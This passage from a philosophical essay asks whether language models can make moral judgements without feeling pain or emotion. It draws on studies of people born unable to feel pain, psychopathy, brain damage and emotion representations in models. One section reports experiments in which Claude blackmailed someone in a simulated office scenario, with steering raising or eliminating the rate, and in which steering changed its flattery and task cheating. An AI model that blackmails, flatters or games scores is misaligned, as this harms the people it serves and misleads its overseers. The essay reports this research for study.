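This reply is less convincing for pain than for colour. Someone who felt pain for the first time might well say, "So that's why people are so desperate to make it stop," which sounds like learning an explanation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, one assumption Jackson's argument needs is that Mary gains information and not just an ability or acquaintance with something. Philosophers still dispute this, and the argument about Vera needs a similar assumption. But even if Nemirow and Lewis are right, the missing ability could matter in practice. People often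 judge how badly something will hurt by imagining it, and Vera would need another way to judge this.

### Judging pains one has never had

Read literally, the first premise rules out too much. Most people who condemn torture have never been tortured, and a man can know that childbirth without pain relief is often terrible. Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that nothing can be a moral agent without feelings, but she accepts this point about childbirth and thinks it is enough to have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. The more plausible version of the premise therefore requires only some experience of suffering, from which one can work out what other kinds are like.

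Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, doubts that people work out from their own experience that suffering is bad. If Mel, who has been sad but never depressed, says that her sadness lets her understand depression, a depressed person could fairly object. No one can imagine what suffering is like for an octopus, yet many people understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. These are good examples of people making moral judgements about suffering they can't imagine. But everyone in them has felt something, as Semler acknowledges, so they can't show that Vera could make such judgements.

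A stronger objection is that what makes something bad may be different from how people know that it is bad. People knew that arsenic was poisonous long before they knew the chemistry that makes it so. Kahane thinks that suffering is bad because of how it feels. Joshua Shepherd and Neil Levy report one of his arguments in *Consciousness and Morality* (2020), that we can't make sense of someone having exactly the same total experience as a person in agony and yet enjoying it. Even if he is right, Vera could still learn that suffering is bad from people who have suffered, since they agree about it almost unanimously and will give up a great deal to avoid it.

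Other philosophers think pain is bad simply because people dislike it. Kahane argues against this view in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*. But if this view is right, Vera's position is even easier to defend, because dislike is the kind of thing people write about.

The critic can reply that moral knowledge is not like knowledge of poisons. Someone who thinks cruelty is wrong only because everybody says so seems not to understand why it is wrong. But Vera can do more than defer to others. She can explain that severe pain stops people sleeping and thinking, that it makes them beg, and that they would undo it if they could. Her explanation would lack only what the pain feels like, which other people could add from experience. This makes her understanding incomplete, but that is very different from not knowing that suffering is bad.

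Knowing how suffering feels doesn't guarantee moral knowledge either. A torturer who was once tortured knows what he is inflicting, and may use that knowledge to hurt his victims more effectively.

### Knowing how bad a pain is

Semler cites the philosopher Lidal Dror, who argues that when someone is hurt, the fact that they were hurt matters, and perhaps how much, but not exactly what the hurt feels like. It is harder to learn from other people how much someone was hurt than to learn that they were hurt.

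Suppose a clinic can treat only one of two patients, and nobody on the staff has had either condition. The first patient has 40 hour-long attacks a year and rates the pain at 9 out of 10. The second has an ache for 200 hours a year and rates it at 3. Multiplying each rating by the hours gives 360 for the first patient and 600 for the second, so by this measure the clinic should treat the second.

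But this calculation assumes that a pain rated 9 is exactly three times as bad as one rated 3, and a ten-point scale doesn't guarantee that. The clinic needs to know how many hours of the ache are as bad as one hour of an attack. The break-even point is 200 divided by 40, or five hours. If people who have had both conditions say they would accept ten hours of the ache to avoid one hour of an attack, the first patient's 40 attacks are as bad as 400 hours of the ache, and the clinic should treat the first patient.

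Vera knows that both pains are bad, but she can't work out from that which one to relieve. The staff can't work it out from their memories of toothache and sprained ankles either. Both Vera and the staff need reports from people who have had the two conditions, and writing can convey those reports well. The staff have one advantage. They know from their own lives that severe pain crowds out everything else in a way that a mild ache doesn't, so they might distrust the first calculation. Vera could learn this too, but only if somebody has written it down and she sees that it applies.

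Her disadvantage would be greater if the patient could not report the pain, as with a baby or someone too weak to speak. People then have to estimate the pain from what they can see, and they may do this partly by imagining the same thing happening to their own bodies.

### People born unable to feel pain

A few people have never felt physical pain, and their judgements offer a partial test. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and two colleagues studied patients with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited disorder. Neurocritic (2006) describes the tests in a blog post, *Misery and Empathy*, and gives the number of patients as 12. Pinpricks, strong pressure and temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius caused them no discomfort. The patients and a large comparison group judged other people's pain in three ways.

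| What they judged | How the patients compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Described situations, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller | No difference in their ratings |
| Faces showing pain | Very similar |
| Video clips of accidents, without visible or audible signs of pain | Lower and more variable ratings, and a weaker emotional reaction |

The clips showed accidents such as a gymnast falling from a bar and a woman falling on a treadmill. Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy tended to judge that other people were in more pain. Danziger and his colleagues found no such link in the comparison group.

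The first task, judging pain from a description, is the closest to what a language model does. The patients' lack of pain made no detectable difference to their judgements. They had apparently learned which things hurt, and roughly how much, from what other people said and did. This counts against the idea that one must have felt a pain to know that it is bad.

The video clips give the critic better evidence. When nobody in the clip screamed or grimaced, the patients often underestimated the pain. The comparison group could perhaps draw on memories of their own falls, while the patients had less experience to use. The patients missed something important because nobody pointed it out, which is a failure of moral acuity.

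Twelve patients are too few to rule out moderate differences on the first two tasks. Unlike Vera, the patients could feel fear, grief and loneliness, so the study shows more about whether moral judgement needs physical pain than about whether it needs any feeling.

A second study suggests that those other feelings may have helped. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that Danziger and colleagues scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 other people while they watched injuries and pained faces. In both groups, the sight of pain activated the insular cortex and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex. Researchers had often taken activity in these regions to mean that observers were simulating the pain with their own pain circuits, but these patients had never felt pain. The regions also respond to grief and social exclusion, so Danziger's team suggested that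 the patients might be drawing on emotional pain.

However, greater activity in these regions went with greater bodily arousal in the comparison group but not in the patients. The patients' empathy scores were related to activity in regions involved in taking another person's perspective, which suggests that they were more deliberately working out what others felt. "It's far from automatic," Danziger says in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*. Some patients may find this very difficult. *The Stuff of Superheroes* describes Paul, a man who has never felt pain and says he has a hard time showing empathy to people who do.

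If Danziger's team are right about emotional pain, the results fit Véliz's view that some experience of suffering is enough. But the team inferred what the patients were doing from where their brains were active, and a brain region can be active for many reasons. Nobody has studied a person with no feelings of any kind, so there is no direct evidence about someone like Vera.

### Semler's agent and Véliz's zombie

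Without such evidence, philosophers have asked which parts of moral agency might require consciousness. Semler defines a moral agent roughly as something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for its actions, and argues that none of the abilities needed for this depends on phenomenal consciousness.

Acting intentionally requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and these often don't feel like anything. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and acts on this belief when she takes her passport to Zurich, but believing it doesn't feel like anything. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard and feel no longing for it.

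A moral agent also needs moral concepts. Semler grants that a being without feelings would lack part of the concept of pain, but points out that people also have a third-person concept of pain, which they apply to others. A being with only this concept could know how pain changes people's behaviour, that people in pain want it to stop, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the being to know its obligations, much as blind people can know a great deal about colour.

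The third ability is responding to moral reasons. Suppose Aleks would injure a bystander if he took the quickest way home. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against that route, and be able to change his route because of it. Seeing or hearing someone's pain may prompt a feeling that helps him notice the bystander, but he could also simply be told. Semler takes the last ability, moral understanding, to consist largely of being able to follow and give explanations and apply them to new cases. It may also require cognitive empathy, which means representing what other people feel without feeling it oneself.

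The argument is weakest on how a being without feelings would notice that a situation is morally serious. Semler says that people without feelings might struggle to do this quickly enough, and that a being without consciousness might have to rely more heavily on other sources of information. The patients who underestimated the pain of silent accidents show how that reliance could fail. Semler also admits that the argument is partly speculative, because no moral agent without consciousness exists. Because of this argument, though, critics have to explain what felt pain could supply that information about pain could not.

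Véliz, who was one of Semler's doctoral supervisors, had offered such an explanation in 2021. She imagines moral zombies, which behave exactly as people do, giving to charity and protecting the vulnerable, but feel nothing. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She describes our feelings as "an internal moral lab". When we consider an act that would injure someone, we imagine the result, remember what pain is like, and flinch. She thinks a machine that feels nothing could only have values as items on a list, perhaps with a number attached to each.

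The patients in Danziger's studies are a problem for the example of the foot. If one of them stepped off a woman's foot because she said it hurt, he would surely be responding to her reason, although he had never felt that kind of pain. Véliz can answer that he has suffered in other ways, but she then has to explain why having been lonely, for example, helps him understand a crushed toe. She also has to explain why it isn't enough for the zombie to know that the woman badly wants the pain to stop. Her best answer is probably that nothing matters to the zombie. That objection is about caring, since it would apply even if the zombie knew everything about pain.

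Véliz's zombie is also, by definition, as good at giving advice as a person, so it would answer the daughter's letter as a thoughtful person would. The thought experiment therefore can't show that a being without feelings must reach worse verdicts, though it may show that such a being doesn't fully understand them.

Véliz also argues that real machines are likely to reach worse verdicts because they follow instructions that only stand in for moral reasons. A programmer who wanted a machine to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry, and it would refuse to vaccinate children until somebody added an exception. As with the rule about kicking animals, this problem affects symbolic AI more than language models. However, post-training can reintroduce a similar problem if a model learns to please its judges when it should tell them something unwelcome.

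One can reject the consciousness requirement without thinking that current models are moral agents. Semler's doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, completed in January 2025, concludes that the language models of the time lacked mental states and had only minimal moral competence. It also argues that a moral agent without consciousness would be unsuited to some roles in the moral community. Keeping a dying woman company may be one of them, since she may want to be with someone who could also be afraid.

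### Experience as a source of moral knowledge

Some philosophers think conscious experience can show us directly that something is wrong, as well as what pain is like. Shepherd and Levy begin their account of this idea with Susanna Siegel's argument that perceptual experience can by itself give us reason to believe something. If you see a blue sky with one cloud in it, your experience presents the sky as really being that way, and you would normally be justified in believing that it is.

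Preston Werner applies a similar idea to morality. In his example, Norma, an ordinary adult, and Pathos, whose empathy is impaired, both see some young people pouring petrol on a cat. Norma has a strong bodily reaction that Pathos lacks. Werner thinks the best explanation is that only Norma's experience represents what is happening as bad.

One difficulty is that right and wrong acts can look the same. If you see one person shoot another in an alley, you may not be able to tell whether it is murder or self-defence. Elijah Chudnoff's account avoids this by combining perception with conscious intuition. When you come across a stranger in trouble, you see that you can help, and you intuit that there is a duty to help people in need. On his view, you can learn a moral truth through intuition that you did not know before, and so correct your earlier beliefs.

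These accounts might explain how people often acquire moral knowledge, but they don't show that this is the only way to acquire it. Pathos can see the petrol and knows what burning does to animals, so he can work out that the act is cruel. Norma will probably realise this sooner, which would matter if there were only a few seconds to stop the act. But her heart may be racing because she has already recognised the act as bad, in which case she didn't learn that from the feeling.

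Shepherd and Levy think that much depends on which kind of consciousness puts us in touch with moral reasons. Philosophers distinguish phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience, from access consciousness, which means that information is available for thinking, planning and acting, whether or not having it feels like anything. Anyone who says that we need felt experience to be in touch with moral reasons has to explain what the feeling adds to the available information. A language model may have something like access consciousness, because a remark near the start of the daughter's letter can affect every part of the model's reply.

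Levy also suggests that consciousness matters for learning. Sleepwalkers have driven cars over long distances, but he argues that they could do so only by using routines they learned while awake. By analogy, a critic could say that moral skill might be exercised without consciousness once it has been learned, but could not be learned without it. But Levy's evidence is about human brains. Language models have learned to translate and to write programs, and if they are not conscious, then at least these skills can be learned without consciousness.

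### Whether understanding in general needs consciousness

Luca and Massimiliano Sassoli de Bianchi argued more broadly in *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) that understanding of any kind is possible without consciousness. They distinguish structural meaning, which is a pattern of relations between concepts, from phenomenal access to meaning, which is the conscious experience of it. Their main example is the mathematical idea of a group. Once Évariste Galois and other mathematicians had defined it, groups had many properties that nobody had yet thought of but that later mathematicians could discover. The meaning of the idea therefore went beyond anything in a conscious mind. They think that language models can learn such structures from text, and that a model which responds to them coherently in new contexts really understands. They accept that Searle's Chinese Room does not understand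 Chinese, because its rulebook contains no model of how concepts are related.

They apply this to Mary as well. They say that when she first sees red, she gains a new way of experiencing information she already understood, but no additional meaning.

Their argument works best for mathematics, and perhaps for fairness, where the relations between concepts may be all there is to understand. The word "pain" seems different because it refers to a feeling. If someone knew how "pain" relates to "injury", "fear" and "relief" but had never felt any of them, most people would say she was missing part of what "pain" means. The Sassoli de Bianchis would call the missing part an enrichment, but they do little to show that it isn't part of the meaning.

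### If a model is conscious, and if it is not

Whether any language model is conscious is unsettled, and there is no generally accepted test for consciousness. Véliz puts the burden of proof on those who say that machines can feel, and suspects that feeling may require a biological body. The Sassoli de Bianchis treat current models as not conscious, but see no strong arguments either way on whether a future model might be.

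A conscious model would not be in Vera's position as described, but it might be little better off. Véliz points out that there could be conscious experience without pain, pleasure or emotion, and such experience would not teach a model what suffering is like. Even if the model could suffer, its suffering would have to inform what it said about other people's suffering. A model learns to write about grief from the words of people who have grieved, and its own feelings could be unconnected to those words. So a critic who accepted that a model was conscious could still doubt that it knew what the daughter was going through.

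If no model is conscious, everything a model knows about suffering comes from others. That is enough for it to know that suffering is bad, and often how bad, because people who have suffered have described it and compared one pain with another. The model is most likely to misjudge the suffering of patients who don't describe it. Someone who has lain awake in pain without calling for help might think to check on those patients.

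## Emotion and care as sources of moral judgement

Remembering such nights helps only if the person cares how the patients are. People who care look for trouble that nobody has reported. On one long-standing view, moral judgement also comes from feelings of this kind, so a model could know a great deal about suffering and still be unable to make moral judgements.

### Sentimentalists and rationalists

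Sentimentalists give emotions and desires the leading role in morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) introduces the idea with a story about a handyman who spent a whole day fitting a skylight for a neighbour he barely knew. The neighbour's wife cooked lunch, and the couple ate it without offering him any. He asked for no payment. The neighbour later suggested that they take a diving course together. The handyman said he would love to but couldn't afford it, and the neighbour went alone. Most readers feel annoyed with the neighbour and think he acted wrongly. Sentimentalists hold that this annoyance explains the judgement, or is part of it.

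In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that we approve of someone's character when considering it gives us a special kind of pleasure. He thought this pleasure came from sympathy, meaning sharing what other people feel. We share our friends' feelings more readily than strangers', so Hume added that we correct our first reactions by taking a more impartial point of view. Adam Smith thought that sympathy works by imagining ourselves in someone else's place, and that we approve of feelings an impartial spectator would share. Sophie de Grouchy warned in 1798 that privileged people who don't go through the "school of pain and adversity" will lack compassion, and a language model arguably hasn't gone through it either.

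The sentimentalist Jesse Prinz argues in *Empirical resolutions to metaethical debates* that when you remember hurting someone and feel guilty, the guilt is your judgement that you did wrong. Shaun Nichols gives emotion a less direct role. He thinks people can follow many kinds of rules, and that a rule seems moral to them when it forbids something that would upset them even without the rule. On his view, they can then apply the rule without feeling anything at the time.

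Rationalists, most famously Immanuel Kant, think that reasoning alone can produce moral judgements. Joshua May, a recent rationalist, argues that people usually reach moral judgements by inference, often fast and unconscious, from facts such as whether somebody meant to do harm. Prinz and his colleagues found that people judged more severely after a bitter drink, but May points out that bad smells and similar tricks have had only minor effects. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, sentimentalists never needed such experiments, because their main evidence is that people condemn the kinds of thing that already make them angry, which rationalists have to treat as a coincidence. A rationalist might answer that people get angry at cheats because they have already seen that cheating is unfair.

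Emotion could matter to moral judgement in several ways, with different consequences for a judge who has none.

| Claim | Applied to the handyman's neighbour | A judge without emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion causes moral judgements | Annoyance leads readers to blame him | Might reach the same judgement another way |
| Emotion is part of moral judgement | Blaming him partly consists in feeling annoyed | Could not make moral judgements at all |
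| Emotion is needed to judge correctly | Readers who felt nothing would miss what he did wrong | Would often judge badly |

If emotion merely causes people's moral judgements, a machine might reach the same judgements without it. The premise that moral judgement needs emotion therefore requires a stronger claim, either that emotion is part of moral judgement or that nobody can judge well without it.

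### Condemning an act without a reason

The best-known experiment in this debate, by Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues, never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. They told undergraduates at the University of Virginia a story about a brother and sister who have sex, and another about cannibalism, both written so that nobody comes to harm. They also invited the students to drink juice after dipping a sterilised cockroach in it, and to sign away their souls after death. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* explains that, for comparison, the researchers used a story about a man who must steal to save his wife, which they expected people to reason about calmly.

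The experimenter disputed each reason the students gave. If someone objected that the siblings might have a deformed child, the experimenter pointed out that they had used contraception. Eventually the students ran out of reasons but still thought the act was wrong. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding" and took it to show that a gut reaction had produced the judgement and the reasons came afterwards.

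One objection is that people may respond to reasons they can't put into words. Peter Railton notes that even careful siblings risk emotional harm, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives the example of the atmosphere at the sister's wedding three years later. The evidence was also thin. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that for almost two decades it consisted of Haidt's single study of 30 people. Edward Royzman and colleagues then offered participants possible reasons, which they readily endorsed. When the researchers excluded everyone who had endorsed one, dumbfounding practically disappeared. But McHugh and colleagues found that Royzman's criteria wrongly excluded people half the time. Under stricter criteria, which wrongly excluded people less than 10% of the time, some participants were still dumbfounded. The effect is probably real but less common than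 Haidt's study suggested.

Condemning an act without being able to say why may not depend on emotion. McHugh and colleagues think that people learn to class acts as wrong through repetition, much as they learn other categories. People get plenty of practice at treating incest as wrong but hardly any at saying why, because they rarely discuss taboos. Emotion can strengthen the habit, but the lack of discussion explains why people struggle to give reasons. A language model could acquire the same habit from text in which people recoil from incest but rarely explain why.

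*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested how GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 judge harmless taboo acts. The models judged much as people do, though they condemned the acts slightly less and were less inclined to say that anyone should stop them. How bothersome the models rated an act predicted how wrong they rated it, but how harmful they rated it did not. People show the same pattern, which psychologists had interpreted as a sign that feelings drive moral judgement. The models could have learned the pattern from text by people who had those feelings, so the pattern alone cannot show that whoever is judging feels anything.

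The cases are a poor test of who judges correctly, since people disagree about whether the acts are wrong. If the acts really harm nobody, the more lenient judge may be the better one.

### Psychopathy and autism

Psychopaths seem to offer a more direct test, because they feel little guilt or empathy. If emotion is needed for moral judgement, they should be bad at it. One way to check is to ask them whether a wrong act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Neil Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014) that children as young as three distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, saying that talking in class would be fine if the teacher permitted it but that hitting would not.

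In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave this test to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders. The psychopaths tended to say that nothing on the list would be acceptable, whoever allowed it. The usual explanation is that, without empathy, they did not see a victim's suffering as a special kind of reason and so could not tell the two kinds of rule apart. But one might expect people who don't care about victims to treat hitting as lightly as talking in class, rather than talking in class as seriously as hitting. Perhaps the psychopaths condemned everything because they wanted to seem reformed.

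In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) redesigned the test to make such strategies less useful. They gave 109 prisoners a forced choice between the categories and found that total psychopathy score did not predict performance, though IQ and some components of psychopathy did. They concluded that there is not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong. This weakens one of the main supports for Nichols's theory, the earlier finding that psychopaths fail the test.

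Psychopaths' moral judgement may still be abnormal in ways that the usual tests miss. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without any feeling for the victim. When its researchers asked separately about physical harm and emotional distress, psychopathic traits affected some of the answers. Even so, Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) describe the overall picture as a puzzling gap between normal moral knowledge and immoral behaviour. Psychopaths' lack of feeling seems to impair their conduct much more than their moral judgement.

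The philosopher Jeanette Kennett compared psychopathy with autism in 2002. She described autistic people who found it hard to tell what others were feeling but tried conscientiously to treat them well, often by working out explicit rules. Many psychopaths, by contrast, read people well enough to manipulate them. Kennett drew the rationalist conclusion that moral agents need to take reasons seriously, and that empathy is not essential.

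A sentimentalist can reply that recognising what someone feels, or cognitive empathy, is different from caring about it. Autistic people often have trouble with the former, but many are upset when they learn that they have hurt somebody, and Blair found that autistic children could tell moral rules from conventional ones. Their conscientiousness may be a way of caring. Kennett's comparison of autistic people with psychopaths is therefore good evidence that moral agents can manage without easily reading other people's feelings, but weaker evidence that they can manage without caring. Language models don't closely resemble either group. They are often good at inferring feelings from what someone writes, and their advice sounds conscientious, but whether they care about anyone is in dispute.

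### When brain damage dulls emotion

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, can blunt compassion, shame and guilt while leaving intelligence largely intact. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) compared six patients who had suffered such damage as adults with 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. Everyone answered questions about 50 scenarios. Of these, 18 raised no moral question, 11 raised a moral question but were fairly unemotional, and 21 involved doing something emotionally repellent.

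The patients differed from the others only on the last group, and only where the choice was hard. They all refused to abandon a baby to escape the burden of looking after it. But they were more willing than the others to smother a baby whose crying would get several people killed. Across the 13 hard scenarios, the odds that a patient would say yes were 4.7 times those for a healthy person. For example, if 40% of healthy people's answers to one scenario were yes, about 76% of patients' answers would be.

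Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the ordinary rules, such as saving lives and not hurting people. Knowing the rule was enough when only one applied, but when two conflicted, other people felt a horror at the act that weighed against it, and the patients did not. Prinz disputes that they were judging by reason alone. He says such patients are often highly emotional and pursue rewards without heeding the bad consequences, so they may have been following their wish to save people without the usual negative feelings to hold them back.

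On either reading, emotion affects people's answers to hard cases, but this doesn't show that it improves them. A utilitarian, who thinks we should do whatever produces the most welfare, would say that the patients answered better than the rest of us. The study also asked "Would you …?", which is about what someone would do rather than what is right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that people's choices can differ from their moral judgements, so the brain damage may have changed the patients' choices more than their opinions of right and wrong.

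*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports a more obvious fault in these patients, who tend to judge acts by their results and neglect intentions. If a woman puts what she believes is poison in a friend's coffee, and it turns out to be sugar, someone who looks only at the result will see little wrong. By nearly every moral theory, that is a serious mistake about her. But the review attributes this neglect of intentions partly to the patients' difficulty in considering anything beyond their current experience, so blunted emotion may not be the whole cause.

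The age at which brain damage occurs also matters. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* describes patients whose damage occurred at 16 or younger. Unlike patients injured as adults, they were more likely than other people to approve of harming somebody for their own benefit, even in easy cases. Adults who lose some of their emotions can apparently rely on what they learned earlier, but a child who lacks those emotions may never learn it.

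This is probably the best human evidence for the need premise. It suggests that a judge needs emotion at some stage, even if not while judging. A child who isn't troubled by another child's tears has little reason to remember what caused them. But a network can learn without being troubled, because training adjusts it after every bad prediction. So emotion might be essential to moral learning in children but unnecessary in a network, unless children also learn something from the emotion that nobody writes down.

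### Emotion concepts inside a model

A language model may also have something that works like emotion. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew et al., Anthropic, 2026) reported internal representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Jeong (2026) explains the method in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*. Researchers have the model write text that conveys an emotion, such as a story about a desperate man, and record its vectors as it writes. They average these vectors and subtract the average for neutral text. To use invented numbers, if the average is (5, 1, 2) for desperate stories and (2, 1, 1) for neutral text, the direction for desperation is the difference, (3, 0, 1). Researchers can then measure how strongly this direction is present when the model reads or writes something else. They can also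 add it to the model's vectors, which is called steering, as Yu and colleagues did with the moral foundations.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that Claude blackmailed someone in 22% of runs of a simulated office scenario. When researchers strengthened the model's pattern for "desperate" and weakened the one for "calm", the rate rose to 72%, and steering in the opposite direction reduced it to zero. Steering also changed how often the model flattered users and cheated on tasks to get a good score. Jeong notes that a model can sound composed while its "desperate" pattern is very active, so its tone is a poor guide to what is causing its behaviour.

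Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions", meaning that they influence the model somewhat as emotions influence people, but do not claim that Claude feels them. The main reason for this caution, given by Zare (2026) in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, is that an internal state can affect behaviour without being experienced. She also reports that the patterns for the current speaker's emotion overlap with those the researchers found using stories about other people. This is what one would expect if the model were using its knowledge of desperation to write a desperate character, as novelists do without being desperate themselves.

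Being able to steer a model's emotional tone isn't enough to show that it has emotions, because steering also works in models that hardly anybody thinks have them. Jeong found that it worked in all nine small models he tried, including GPT-2, a primitive model from 2019 with 124 million adjustable numbers. An independent program that classifies emotions detected the intended change in 37 of 40 comparisons. Steering can also disrupt a model. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), pushing a model towards joy left its writing fluent, but pushing it towards anger mostly produced garbled swearing.

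The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross don't think emotion requires a body or consciousness, and are willing to say that a frightened crowd has a collective emotion. But they think emotions both help us interpret a situation and reorganise how we deal with it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while. They accept that Claude does some of the interpreting, but say that its emotion patterns only change what it writes, as any other feature of the conversation might.

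The argument that nothing gets reorganised relies on the network's structure staying the same each time it runs. That premise is true, but the argument is incomplete. How much each token draws on the others depends on the vectors, so a strong "desperate" pattern could in principle make the model concentrate on threats and ignore other things. The experiments discussed measured what the model wrote and chose, so they don't rule this out.

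Emotional associations can make a model's moral judgement worse. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took thousands of short first-person accounts and added an emotion to each without changing the act, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models rated how acceptable each act was from 1 to 7. The added emotions had the largest effect on Qwen-3-8B, a small model. Positive emotions raised its ratings by 1.21 points on average, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed much less. On a second set of cases, which paired reasonable claims with unreasonable ones, the added emotion led models to rate the unreasonable claim higher in up to 20% of comparisons.

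Human raters showed no such systematic shift. Saim and Jiang suggest that the models absorbed a link between pleasant words and approval from their training text. Remorse was an exception, because it made acts more acceptable to the models even though it is unpleasant. This may be less of a mistake than it looks, since people tend to think better of someone who regrets what they did. But these experiments changed the emotion of the person in the story, not the judge's, so they provide little evidence about whether a judge needs emotions.

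### Lazar's dilemma for sentimentalists

In an article for the Cosmos Institute, Seth Lazar asks what a morally competent model would mean for sentimentalism. The model might be a counterexample if it feels nothing, or evidence for sentimentalism if its moral judgements turn out to depend on circuits that work like emotions.

The first possibility is that a model judges well and has nothing like emotion. This would refute the claim that emotion is needed to judge correctly, but not Nichols, who allows people to apply a moral rule without feeling anything, or Smith, who thought that most of our moral judgements apply general rules drawn from earlier emotional reactions. A model could have learned such rules from people who did have the reactions. Emotion would then be the original source of moral knowledge, and sentimentalists could still be right about where morality comes from. But the critic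 of language models could no longer hold the no-substitute premise, because the model would have learned from text what people had learned through emotion.

A competent model that feels nothing would be harder for Prinz to explain, because he says that his opponents need to produce clear cases of moral judgement without emotion, and the model looks like one. He can reply that people who use moral words dispassionately may be expressing a different kind of thought. But if every unemotional judgement counts as a different kind of thought, no case could show that he is wrong.

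Finding emotion patterns active while the model considers a case wouldn't be enough to show that its judgements depend on functional emotions. Brain scans have long shown emotional activity in people making moral judgements, and Prinz himself accepts that scans alone can't show whether the emotion causes the judgement or only accompanies it. Researchers could run a better test on a model by suppressing its patterns for compassion and indignation, then checking whether it still recognised cruelty in unfamiliar cases. The blackmail experiment didn't test this, because it measured what the model did and not how it judged blackmail.

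If suppressing those patterns spoiled the model's judgement, sentimentalists would have new evidence for their view. But this evidence would not help the critic, because the model would then have the emotions that good judgement requires. The critic could object only by insisting that the emotions must be felt.

### Being moved by one's own verdict

A critic can accept all this and still say that a model's verdicts are not moral judgements, because they don't motivate the model. Motivational internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement always motivates the person who makes it, at least a little. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, if I judge that I ought to stop downloading films, I must have some motivation to stop, even if I carry on. If I have none, I don't really think that downloading them is wrong.

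Internalism leads to an argument for sentimentalism. If moral judgements motivate by themselves, and plain beliefs never do, then moral judgements must consist at least partly of something like desire. John McDowell rejects the second premise. He thinks that seeing a reason to help someone can explain why a good person helps, without a separate desire.

The usual counterexample to internalism is the amoralist, who sincerely believes that stealing is wrong but doesn't care. In 1952, R. M. Hare offered internalists a way to explain such people. He pointed out that we sometimes use a moral word as if it were in inverted commas, to report what others think, like an anthropologist who uses the word "taboo" correctly but avoids nothing because of it. Perhaps the amoralist is only reporting what others think when he calls stealing wrong.

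The philosopher Michael Smith compared the amoralist to someone blind from birth who uses a machine to name the colour of anything reliably. It is at least debatable whether that person has fully mastered colour words, and Smith thought that being right every time would not settle the question. His opponents, called externalists, reply that the amoralist seems easy to imagine. An amoralist may even disagree with everyone around him about what is wrong, and then he can hardly be reporting their opinion.

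To find out what ordinary people think, Prinz told 20 participants about Frank, who says it is wrong for the other members of his fraternity to smoke marijuana. Frank feels no anger or disgust when they smoke, then smokes some himself and feels no shame. Nearly 90% thought that Frank really found smoking acceptable. This result fits internalism, but participants may have doubted Frank's sincerity because he broke his own rule, whatever he felt. Prinz also admits that people could be mistaken about what a moral judgement is.

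Hare's description fits a network fresh from pretraining well, because "wrong" in its output indicates what the writer of the passage it is continuing would probably say next. The network has no settled view of its own to be indifferent to, so it isn't an amoralist.

After post-training, however, an assistant that calls an act wrong will often also decline to help with it, suggest an alternative, or warn the person the act might hurt. If motivation means only a tendency for one's judgement to affect one's conduct, such a model has some. The weaker kind of internalism requires no more than that, and many internalists now define moral attitudes by their role in a person's psychology, since moral thoughts don't all share one characteristic feeling.

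The study of taboo acts suggests this tendency is uneven. In the study's second part, GPT-5 acted as an agent that could carry out requests. It consistently condemned the harmless taboo acts but often helped when someone asked it to arrange one. In a comparison case where the user openly meant harm, it always refused. GPT-5's use of "wrong" therefore seems to guide its conduct when somebody would get hurt, but to be closer to Hare's inverted-commas sense when the act is merely taboo.

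But helping with something one disapproves of does not always show indifference. A librarian may lend a book she thinks is vile because she believes readers should choose for themselves. GPT-5 could have a similar view about what people do with their dead dogs. The refusals are ambiguous too, since a spam filter reliably blocks fraudulent messages without disapproving of fraud. If post-training has only taught a model to refuse requests that sound malicious, its verdict and its refusal might come from separate habits.

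Lazar separates knowing which reasons support an action from being disposed to act on them, and says that his own research has mostly tested the knowing. He also notes that a person can have either without the other. Some people, for example, understand reasons badly but still tend to do the right thing. For a model, the useful question is whether its conduct changes when the reasons change. Suppose an assistant is helping a daughter arrange a surprise visit to her dying mother, and learns from a nurse's note that visitors frighten the mother. If it stops and asks the daughter what to do, though nobody has told it to watch for such things, the mother's fear has influenced its conduct.

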